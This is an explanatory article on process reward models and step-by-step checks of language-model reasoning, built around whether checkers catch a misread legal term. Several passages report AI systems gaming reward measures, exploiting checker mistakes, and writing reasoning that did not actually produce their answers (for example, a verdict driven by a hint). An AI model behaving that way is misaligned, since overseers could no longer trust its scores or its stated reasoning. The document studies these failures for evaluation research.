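# Step-by-step checks on language model reasoning, and whether they can confirm that concepts are used as intended

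## What a step check examines, and what it is to use a concept as intended

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. On questions that take several steps to answer, a model usually does better if it writes out its reasoning first. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

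A step check is a judgement on one step of a model's reasoning, given the question and the steps before it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows a typical step-by-step solution. The problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, turns this into 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands it to 5x = 6x − 14, and gets x = 14. Each line of the solution is a step. If the model had expanded the bracket to 6x − 7, the check on that line should fail and the checks on the earlier lines should still pass.

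The boundary between steps is partly a matter of convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line. Others split the reasoning at every sentence or blank line. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out that such rules can produce steps of uneven size, because models lay out their reasoning differently.

The checker may be a person, another model or, for reasoning in a formal language, a proof-checking program. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. They marked a step neutral if it was appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. Researchers use labels like these to train process reward models, which score steps automatically.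 The labellers needed no separate instruction about what the words meant, because a word like "numerator" has one sense in school algebra and they all knew it.

### Supervising outcomes and supervising process

Outcome supervision means grading or training a model only on its final answer, while process supervision means doing so on each step of its reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school word problems. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. But among problems with a right final answer, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's, though the raters often disagreed and the estimates are rough.

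In one of their examples, which they chose because it was bad, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model multiplied 3 by 2, doubled the result and correctly answered 12, but along the way it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The arithmetic is right, but that sentence makes no sense in English, and training on final answers gives a model no reason to fix it.

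One reason to check steps is to get better answers. Lightman and colleagues trained one checker on step labels and another on final answers, then had each choose among many candidate solutions to harder mathematics problems. The step checker chose a correct answer on 78% of the problems, more than the answer checker did. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little gain of this kind. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to having collected far more step labels. Both results come from mathematics, and OpenAI's announcement of the later work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), left open how far the gain would extend to other subjects.

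The other motive is to let people approve a piece of reasoning without having to judge its results. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made this case in *The spectrum* (2022). Ought defined a process-based system as one that rests on a breakdown of the task that humans can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to rely on, so they trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that much important work is like this. Nobody can train a model on the outcomes of thirty-year forecasts or most policy decisions, because those outcomes arrive too late or cost too much to measure. They also argued that a system optimised for a measured outcome will eventually find ways to raise the measure that its designers did not want, whereas supervising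 the steps gives it no outcome measure to game. They expected most real systems to mix the two kinds of supervision.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes objected that each printed step is the outcome of a black-box process, so supervising the printed steps still means supervising outcomes, only smaller ones. He called the idea an equivocation between a plan for how people train and run the system and a hope that the printed process is the only relevant one.

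### Four questions about a step

Step checks are a natural fit for decisions made under written rules, since the person who receives the verdict often has no answer key to compare it with. In *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021) use "statutory reasoning" to mean deciding whether a statute applies to a described case. Here is an invented example.

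A benefit is open to people with an income below 30,000, and the rule defines income as income before tax. An applicant earns 34,000, pays 6,500 in tax and keeps 27,500. Asked whether she qualifies, a model writes that her income is 27,500, that this is below 30,000, and that she therefore qualifies. She does not qualify, because her income under the rule is 34,000.

A checker can put four separate questions to the steps of this chain:

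- *Is the arithmetic right?* It is. 34,000 less 6,500 leaves 27,500, and 27,500 is less than 30,000.
- *Does each step follow from the earlier ones?* If her income is 27,500 and the limit is 30,000, then she is under the limit.
- *Are the premises true?* She does earn 34,000 and does pay 6,500. Whether her income is 27,500 is harder to say.
- *Do the words mean what the person or rule setting the task meant?* "Income" does not.

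The third question is difficult because its answer depends on the fourth. "Her income is 27,500" is true if "income" means take-home pay but false under the rule's definition. A checker who assumes the everyday sense without noticing will call the premise true, which is correct only in that sense.

Published criteria for steps mostly cover the first three questions. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in use into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information in the query. If the query gives 1955 as the year of Einstein's death, a step that gives 1965 fails. A step is valid if its calculations and inferences are correct, so a chain that gives 1879 as his year of birth and 76 as his age at death cannot validly arrive at 1965. A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs, so "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails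 if no earlier step supplied the 42. A step has utility if it helps towards the right answer. None of the four explicitly covers the intended meaning of a term. Groundedness comes closest, because a checker can find that the figure of 27,500 conflicts with the definition of income, but only if the query includes that definition.

The intended meaning of a term is the meaning that the person or rule setting the task gives it. Usually nobody writes it down, and the ordinary sense is a good guess. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) quotes a maxim from the legal writers Scalia and Garner that words have their everyday meaning unless the context shows a technical one. The paper also suggests that language models read words in roughly their ordinary sense because they learned from ordinary writing. This works well unless a rule gives a common word a technical sense, as the benefit rule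 does.

The model uses the concept of income as intended only if it counts 34,000 as the applicant's income wherever the amount matters, and its verdict depends on doing so. A chain of reasoning can fail to meet these conditions in more than one way.

### Three versions of the income chain

The table shows three chains that a model might write about the applicant. In the right-hand column, the prompt also contains a hint, which is a remark that the caseworker expects to refuse the application.

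| | Shift of meaning | Consistent misreading | Unused steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The rule defines income as income before tax. | She earns 34,000 and pays 6,500 in tax. | The rule defines income as income before tax. |
| Step 2 | She earns 34,000, pays 6,500 in tax and has 27,500. | Her income is 27,500. | Her income is 34,000. |
| Step 3 | Her income of 27,500 is below 30,000. | 27,500 is below 30,000. | 34,000 is not below 30,000. |
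| Verdict | She qualifies. | She qualifies. | She does not qualify. |
| Fault | "Income" changes sense after step 1. | "Income" has the wrong sense throughout. | The verdict came from the hint. |

A term shifts in meaning when it has one sense in one step and another in a later step. A checker can catch this from the written steps alone, but has to check whether "income" means the same thing in step 3 as in step 1. Someone who reads step 3 with only step 2, and checks the subtraction and the comparison, will miss the shift.

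Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, found a small-scale case of a model abandoning a definition it had been given. They told the model to treat one word as if it were another, for example to read "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59% and cut that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. When they added a sentence that used "mouse" in its ordinary sense between the instruction and the test, the model went back to preferring "mouse". They tested only sentence completion on one fairly small model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct), so the result is weak evidence of how often long chains drift. But a chain of thought also adds sentences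 after the definition, and one about what the applicant has left after tax could shift the model's use of "income" towards take-home pay in much the same way.

If a model misreads a term the same way throughout, its steps agree with one another, so the checker needs the rule's definition to catch the error. A careful step check can use the definition if the question includes it, but the question often leaves it out, because many systems show a model only a few passages retrieved from a long document. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) ran retrieval over commercial contracts and found the relevant definition in only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. Nothing in that clause indicates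 the narrow definition. Wu and Xiao asked whether the duty extends to a confusingly similar name that the exhibit leaves out. A model answered incorrectly when it saw the reporting clause without the definition, and correctly when it had the definition.

Their larger tests measure separately whether a model can follow a definition and whether it notices that one is missing. GPT-6-astra, an OpenAI model, followed a redefinition stated in the prompt on 99.8% of items. On a different set of questions, about common words that the researchers had redefined, it answered 36.5% wrongly when they withheld the definition, compared with 4.2% for words in their usual meaning. Asking again often fails to catch such errors. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 229 of 761 such synthetic questions wrong at first, and on 93 of them it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. Having the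 model define the term itself barely helped. Its accuracy was 70% with no definition, 71% with one it wrote from its own knowledge, and 97% with the source's definition.

These figures need some caution. Models drafted most of the answer keys. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of them picked because two screening models had disagreed, and found 14 invalid or poorly supported. In the real contracts, supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors. Wu and Xiao also graded the answers without looking at chains of thought. But if a step checker has only the passage that the model had, and also fills in the usual meaning, it will approve every step. A chain is a degenerate case when every step check passes although the intended meaning is wrong or absent, and the clearest example is a consistent misreading with the definition out of view.

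An answer key would expose the error for this applicant, but not for most others. Someone who earns 25,000 qualifies whether income means pay before tax or after it, and someone who keeps 40,000 after tax fails on both readings. The misreading changes the result only for people who earn 30,000 or more before tax and keep less than 30,000 after it. The model would get full marks on a set of test cases that included nobody in that range.

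Unused steps are written steps that read correctly but have no effect on the model's answer. In the right-hand chain, the definition is correct, "income" keeps its intended meaning, the comparison is sound and the verdict is right. The answer to all four questions is yes, and the chain also passes a check on the final answer. But the model would have refused the application whatever the steps said, because of the remark about the caseworker. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that a model's written reasoning need not represent its internal reasoning, and Byrnes's objection is strongest in this case. The chain is a different kind of degenerate case, because the intended meaning appears in the text but played no part in producing the verdict.

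Rereading the steps can't reveal this, so the checker has to run the model again under changed conditions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes validity from faithfulness. A chain is valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. To test faithfulness, the paper proposes changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. In the applicant's case, a tester could replace 34,000 with 24,000 in step 2 and let the model continue from there. If it still refuses her, the written steps are weak evidence of how it decided. However, the model might have found the real figure in the application, in which case it would be right to refuse her. Changing the hint avoids this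 ambiguity. If the model approves the same applicant when the hint says the caseworker expects to approve her, the hint was affecting the verdict, however well the original steps read.

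## How step checkers are trained and what their scores certify

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model that researchers have trained further on labelled steps. It reads a question and the steps written so far, and returns a score r between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Training pushes r towards the step's label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The usual penalty is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0. When steps that the model cannot tell apart carry different labels, the score with the lowest average penalty is the share of them labelled correct.

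A score of 0.95 is a prediction that about 95% of similar steps would be labelled "correct". The prediction is approximate, since Lightman and colleagues found that their large PRM was slightly biased towards approving steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts PRMs, which predict a verdict, with programs, which check a step against a rule. A model trained to maximise a PRM's scores can learn to exploit its mistakes.

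The value of the prediction depends on who or what assigned the labels, because each source gives "correct" a somewhat different meaning. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation, sampled continuations and automated judges as the common sources. Some researchers now also take labels from formal logic tools.

### Human labels and the first error

The human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues are public as PRM800K. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. For most of the data, the researchers chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that had wrong final answers, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions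 end in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

PRM800K includes a solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The labeller marked the first two steps neutral, since they only lay out a plan. The third step factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is 320,000. The labeller marked it negative and stopped there, leaving the remaining thirteen steps unlabelled. It is hard to say whether one of those steps is correct, because it properly applies the right method, taking the lower power of each shared prime factor, to the wrong factorisation.

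Researchers avoid the question by labelling prefixes. A prefix is the question together with all the steps up to some point. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a prefix is correct if it contains no step whose conclusion is false or fails to follow from what came before. Adding steps cannot repair an incorrect prefix, so the labels for the solution above run 1, 1, 0 and then 0 to the end. Finding the first 0 is the whole task. (This leaves aside solutions in which the model notices its own mistake and goes back.)

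Uesato and colleagues had used nearly the same scheme. They asked raters to find the first step with a major mistake, then labelled every step before it correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if it had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The first criterion concerns the step itself and the second concerns the answer, so a step that misreads a word can meet one without meeting the other.

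Stopping at the first error also made it easier to compare process supervision with outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues point out that both kinds of label give the same information about a solution with no mistakes, and that for a flawed one, both show there is a mistake but only the step labels show where. In their main comparison, the step checker picked a correct answer on 78% of problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. But the two checkers had learned from different solutions, and the answer checker had about ten times as many. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used labels from the large PRM, which had learned to imitate human ones. Checkers trained on step labels still did better at every size of training set.

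A positive label in PRM800K certifies that a screened reader, who knew the final answer, judged the step correct, reasonable and useful. A high score from the trained PRM certifies less, because the PRM can be wrong about how the reader would have judged the step. In one example from the PRM800K paper, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution counts five favourable outcomes, one for each colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either. The PRM accepted this step and the resulting answer of 1/6, when the correct answer is 1/3.

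### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a PRM's user has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. This is right if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are. The alternative is to use the lowest score, on the principle that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step.

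Multiplying the step scores and taking the lowest one can rank solutions differently. Suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.98, and a twenty-step solution scores 0.97 on every step. The short solution has a slightly higher product (0.553 against 0.544), but the long one has a much higher minimum (0.97 against 0.60). In practice, the choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, whose accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Counting neutral steps as negative changed each figure by less than a percentage point.

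*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, includes an exam question where step scores helped reveal an error that an answer checker missed. The first term of an arithmetic sequence is 18, the sums of its first six and first seven terms are equal, and the task includes finding the thirteenth term. The answer checker gave 0.84 to a solution that ended in −8 and only 0.73 to one that ended in the correct −18. The wrong solution added up the first six terms incorrectly. The step checker gave that step 0.53 and two later steps 0.38, while the printed steps of the other solution all scored at least 0.85.

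An error that doesn't lower any step's score won't lower the product or the minimum of those scores either. If a reasoning chain misreads "income" throughout and each of its four steps scores 0.99, the product is 0.96 and the minimum is 0.99.

### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, and raters often disagree. Wang and colleagues replaced the rater with a calculation that needs only the problem's reference answer. To label a step, they give a model the question and the solution up to and including that step, and have it finish the solution N times. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If six of eight continuations reach the reference answer, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

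They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which differs from whether the step itself is correct. A model may reach the correct answer after a bad step because it corrects the mistake, doesn't use the step or makes a second error that cancels the first. It may also fail after a good step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. Jia and colleagues object that such a score measures the success of later steps, which makes the error hard to locate. *R-PRM* (2025) describes bias and noise in these labels as unavoidable.

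Another weakness of the hard label is that extra sampling makes it more likely to mark a bad step as good. If continuations from a bad step reach the right answer one time in ten, at least one of four will do so 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. The soft label does not have this problem, because it settles near 0.1 as N grows. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time at N = 4, and agreement fell as N rose. They still trained on hard labels with N = 8, partly for convenience and partly because checkers trained on either kind of label performed about equally well. They also used a much smaller model to write the continuations for training than the one behind the 86% figure, so the training labels may have been less accurate.

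Even so, the method works well for getting more right answers. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on harder mathematics problems, a checker trained on continuation labels did better than one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to a training set that was four times as large and contained solutions more like those the checker had to judge. They also used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. After this training, the accuracy of the model Mistral-7B on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%.

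Jia and colleagues train a checker without the continuations, using only whether each whole solution reached the right answer. They rely on the weakest-link principle to identify the faulty step. The checker gives every prefix a probability of containing an error, and its prediction for the whole solution is a weighted average of these probabilities, with most weight on the highest. When they used the highest probability alone, the checker became an ordinary answer checker that gave meaningful scores only at the last step. The weighted average spreads the training signal over earlier steps, but the reference answer is still the only outside information about what is correct.

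### Verifiers that write a critique

The PRMs described so far score the text directly. *ScalePRM* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of verifier. An answer verifier returns one yes or no, a step verifier returns a verdict for each step and one for the whole solution, and a critique-writing verifier also writes a rationale before each verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes this last type as thinking before judging, with the score computed from both the critique and the steps.

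In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained ThinkPRM, a verifier of this kind. They gave solutions from PRM800K to an open-weight reasoning model and asked it to critique each step. They kept a critique only if it was not too long and gave every step a readable verdict that matched the human label. They trained ThinkPRM on a thousand of these critiques, which cover about 8,000 human labels, and it outperformed a conventional PRM trained on roughly 100 times as many labels. Reasoning models without such training were unreliable verifiers. Some got stuck in loops, and some solved the problem themselves instead of judging the given solution.

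Khalifa and colleagues print a critique of a solution about a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The solution states that the cut leaves the surface area unchanged because three small faces disappear and three new ones appear. The critique expresses doubt about this claim, works through which faces are lost and gained, and correctly accepts it. A critique of the income chain could likewise examine whether "income" means pay before or after tax.

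However, the selection process does not reward critiques for asking that question. The filter compares each critique's verdict with the human label but does not grade its reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that some spurious critiques may remain. If a human labeller misreads "income" as take-home pay and marks the step correct, the filter keeps a critique that makes the same mistake and discards one that catches it. When a critique-writing verifier marks a step "correct", it is still predicting a human label, though it also gives an argument. That argument is itself a chain of thought, so it may not be what produced the verdict.

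### Labels from formal tools and constructed problems

Labels need not depend on anyone's judgement if the steps are in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FoVer, in which a model writes solutions in such a language and a program labels each step. The program is Z3, an automated solver, for logic problems and Isabelle, a proof assistant, for word problems.

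Their simplest example is to show C from three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A. Suppose the model's first step is "A implies B, and A, so B". The solver searches for a way to make its premises true and its conclusion false. There is none, so the step gets the label "correct". The second step is "B, and A implies B, so C". If B is true and C is false, both premises hold but the conclusion fails, so the label is "incorrect". The step should have used "B implies C" instead of "A implies B".

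This label is exact but narrower than a human one. The solver checks whether each step follows from the premises it uses, including earlier results, so a step that follows from an earlier mistake can be labelled correct on its own even though its prefix is incorrect. A, B and C have no meaning beyond their place in the formulas. If A stands for "her income is below 30,000", the solver returns the same result whichever sense of "income" the writer meant. In the word problems, Isabelle receives the conditions as formal premises, so a label certifies that a step follows from those premises but not that they match the original wording.

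Kamoi and colleagues used these labels to build a training set of 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, and trained PRMs on it for reasoning in ordinary language. When the PRMs chose among seven solutions, average accuracy on logic and mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher than with the same models without this training. The gains are small but fairly surprising, since the training steps were formal and the test solutions were not. *VeriBound* (2026) notes that there had been no formal account of why the skill should carry over.

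Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, construct reasoning errors instead of labelling those a model happens to make. They generate a chain of symbolic reasoning and have a prover confirm each step. Then they corrupt one step, for example by changing its conclusion or applying a rule backwards. If they changed the conclusion, the prover checks that the new one does not follow from the earlier steps. The prover then recomputes the rest of the chain as though the corrupted step were true. This gives one correct chain and one wrong one, with the position of the first error known. They then translate both into ordinary language. Process reward models trained on such pairs were better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems, with average accuracy rising from 52.8% to 59.1% for one model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for another. The improvement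 transferred only weakly to mathematics.

Labels in the constructed data are cleaner than continuation labels because they apply to the step itself and do not depend on how the solution ends. But Chi and Wang use the same mapping from symbols to words in both chains of a pair, so that the two differ only in their reasoning. A term therefore has the same meaning in the wrong chain as in the right one, and a PRM trained on these pairs gets no examples in which the error is a changed meaning. Chi and Wang also caution that their templates may not cover the errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

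### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

Labels based on final answers can be harmful because bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer, as it often did in the 2022 experiments of Uesato and colleagues. For their model trained to imitate human solutions, using a step checker to pick from 96 candidates cut the share of right-answer solutions with a bad step from 11.4% to 3.5%. An answer checker reduced it almost as much, to 4.4%, even though it was trained without step labels.

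The researchers' explanation is that recognising a sensible step is easier than working out the answer, so a model trained to predict right answers learns to look for sensible steps. The model's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers warned against expecting the same result in other fields, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to the right number. A decision on whether to grant a benefit has only two possible outcomes, so a wrong step can easily lead to the right one.

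Later models are far stronger, but training them on answers alone can still damage the reasoning they write. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, studied this in chess, where a chess engine can check much of what a model writes. They taught two models to set out their analysis in a fixed format, with candidate moves, likely continuations and an estimated chance of winning after each move. Then they rewarded the models only for the final move. Accuracy on the best move rose from about 21% to 53% or 54%, but the error in the estimated winning chances grew by 46% for one model and 112% for the other. The share of positions in which the second model chose the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 98% to 31%.

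To remedy this, Kim and colleagues extract each claim from the written analysis, compare it with the engine's output or the rules of chess, and add the result to the reward. This method, which they call verifiable process supervision, needs no PRM because programs check the claims. Accuracy on the final move stayed about the same, agreement between the analysis and the move rose to about 98% in both models, and the estimated winning chances became more accurate than before the reward training.

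They repeated the experiment on grade-school mathematics with a much smaller model. Training on answers alone raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of their own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The paper's abstract also reports that arithmetic within the steps got worse, but its results table shows a slight improvement over the model before reward training, from 63.8% to 65.8%. The mathematics results therefore show that answers drifted away from the written reasoning, but not that the calculations got worse. With the extra rewards for steps, correct arithmetic rose to 90.5% and agreement between answer and reasoning to 88.9%.

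### When the misreading gives the right answer

Another applicant for the benefit earns 28,000 before tax and keeps 23,000. The limit is 30,000, and the rule counts income before tax. A model writes "Her income is 23,000." This step wrongly uses income after tax, but she qualifies on either figure. If a model continues from this step eight times and compares 23,000 with the limit each time, all eight continuations reach the correct verdict, so the step's soft label is 8/8 = 1 and its hard label is 1. The correct step, "Her income is 28,000", gets the same labels.

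The misreading does lead to the wrong verdict for the applicant with an income of 34,000 before tax and 27,500 after tax, because she does not qualify. If all eight continuations keep the misread figure, the label is 0. If one of them goes back to the rule, uses 34,000 and concludes that she does not qualify, the soft label is 1/8 but the hard label is 1. A checker trained on hard labels then learns to approve the misreading even in this case.

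Suppose that 5% of applicants are like her and would get different verdicts on the two readings. A model that always misreads "income", but makes no other mistakes, gives everyone else the right verdict, so it scores 95% on outcomes. In training data on 1,000 applicants, the misread step is labelled correct at least 950 times. A PRM whose scores didn't depend on the amounts would learn to give that step about 0.95.

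A better PRM could use the amounts to learn to give the step a low score for just those 50 applicants. Its predictions would then match the labels almost perfectly, but it would have learned only when the misreading changes the verdict, and it would still score the misreading close to 1 for the other 950. More data of the same kind or a better model to write the continuations would not help, because the labels already accurately record whether the step leads to the right answer, and for those 950 applicants it does. Adding more applicants from the range where the two readings give different verdicts would strengthen the signal, but someone would first have to suspect that there were two readings.

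The other sources of labels treat the step differently:

| Source of the label | What decides it | Label for "Her income is 23,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Human labeller | The labeller's understanding of the rule | Incorrect if the labeller knows the definition, otherwise probably correct |
| Continuations | The reference verdict | Correct |
| Critique-writing verifier | A prediction of the human label | Probably whatever the human labellers would have said |
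| Formal tool | The premises in the formal version | Correct if the formal version defines income as pay after tax |
| Program that computes income from the rule | The figure of 28,000 | Incorrect |

Human labels are better than continuation labels here, but only if the labeller applies the intended definition. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the final answer because it can sometimes clear up a labeller's own misunderstanding. In this case it would reinforce the misunderstanding, since a labeller who reads "income" as take-home pay would see the expected verdict and have no reason to reconsider.

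The last row applies the chess method of Kim and colleagues to the benefit. In chess, the engine supplies a reference value for the winning chance after each move, so a false claim fails even when the chosen move is right. Similarly, a program that computes income from the rule would reject "Her income is 23,000". The arithmetic check in their mathematics experiment would accept it, because that check only tests whether a stated calculation is correct, and 28,000 − 5,000 is 23,000. The income program can catch the error because someone has written the intended meaning of "income" into it. That is feasible for one defined quantity in one rule, but much harder for terms such as "reasonable" or "suitable" that no program can compute.

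## Which errors step checkers miss

To measure how often a step checker is wrong, researchers need solutions whose errors are known. They can ask experts to mark the mistakes that models make on their own, or plant mistakes in correct solutions. Most recent papers on process reward models (PRMs) report scores on one benchmark of each kind.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a checker a mathematics problem and a complete solution, and asks it to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Twelve open-weight models wrote the 3,400 solutions, to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the errors. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and about 30% were dropped.

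The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the right step and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. F1 stays low if either share is low, so a checker that passes everything scores 0. On grade-school problems, the Math-Shepherd checker named the right step in 32.4% of flawed solutions and passed 91.7% of correct ones. Its F1 score is 47.9, while the ordinary average of the two shares is 62.

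Zheng and colleagues also tested critics, which are general language models prompted to read the whole solution and look for the error. The table adds two PRMs, one from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and one from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The second, also called GPRM, writes a critique of each step with the rest of the solution in view. A label such as 7B means that the model has 7 billion parameters.

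| Checker | Type | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | PRM, continuation labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5 |
| PRM of Xie and colleagues, 7B | PRM, corrected continuation labels | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, filtered continuation labels | 73.5 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM that writes critiques | 75.8 |
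| o1-mini | Critic | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model released in 2024, has the best ProcessBench score, 87.9. Neither 2026 paper tests a newer general model on ProcessBench, so current models can probably score higher. Specialised PRMs have improved more slowly. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still has the best overall result of the PRMs compared, which the paper attributes to large-scale process supervision.

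Differences in training labels explain a good part of the spread in scores. Xie and colleagues trained PRMs on the same 128,000 solutions with different labels. Plain continuation labels gave an F1 of 30.4. F1 rose to 44.3 when they stopped counting continuations that succeeded by correcting the step being labeled. It reached 57.4 when they also used the PRM's predictions to revise labels that strongly conflicted with them.

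ProcessBench also qualifies the earlier finding that wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to the right number, because on hard problems a correct answer was poor evidence of correct steps. Among solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found errors in 3.5% for grade-school problems, but in 32.2% and 51.8% for the two olympiad-level sets. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or before, and stronger models may do better.

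The annotators' instructions list mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, and define a conceptual error as misunderstanding or misapplying a concept from mathematics or from the problem. But Zheng and colleagues did not ask annotators to record the type of each error, because they thought the errors were too hard to classify. A checker could therefore miss every conceptual error and still score well, and nobody could tell from its F1. The agreement rule may also have removed some relevant cases, since experts are likely to disagree about a solution whose correctness depends on how one reads a term.

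One of the printed examples involves a misapplied concept. The task is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the symmetry of cosine about 180° to derive cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Cosine does have that symmetry, but it implies cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152. The solution's formula gives n = 28.

QwQ-32B-Preview found the error by substituting θ = 30° and comparing cos 150° with cos 30°, which differ. The false formula fails for that value, so the model did not have to work out what "symmetric about 180°" means. "Her income is 27,500" can't be tested this way, because the figure is right for take-home pay and substituting other amounts into the calculation would not show that "income" in the rule means something else.

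### Errors sorted by kind

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) sort errors into categories in *PRMBench*. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a particular kind of fault, which produced 6,216 cases with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers inspected a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes to be correct examples of the intended fault.

Of the nine categories, these come closest to the misuse of a concept:

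- *Domain consistency* tests whether a checker notices a statement or theory that is valid elsewhere but not in the present problem.
- *Prerequisite sensitivity* tests whether it notices that a condition or assumption is missing.
- *Step consistency* tests whether it notices that one step contradicts another.

Each category's score combines performance on correct and wrong steps, and random guessing gets about 50. The table includes redundancy, where a step adds nothing to the solution, because it matters later, when scores are used as rewards.

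| Category | Humans | Average of 14 open PRMs | GPT-4o | GPRM-14B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain consistency | 81.3 | 56.3 | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 81.6 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Step consistency | 85.0 | 58.1 | 69.7 | 76.1 |
| Redundancy | 80.2 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 69.5 |
| All nine categories | 83.8 | 57.7 | 66.8 | 74.6 |

GPRM-14B has closed much of the gap to the human score on domain consistency, but it is still almost 16 points behind on missing prerequisites. The human scores come from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees, who judged 50 cases per category, so they are not an upper limit. GPRM's score may also overstate its ability, because Zhang and colleagues trained it partly on errors inserted by a model and partly on PRM800K, and PRMBench consists of errors that a model inserted into PRM800K solutions.

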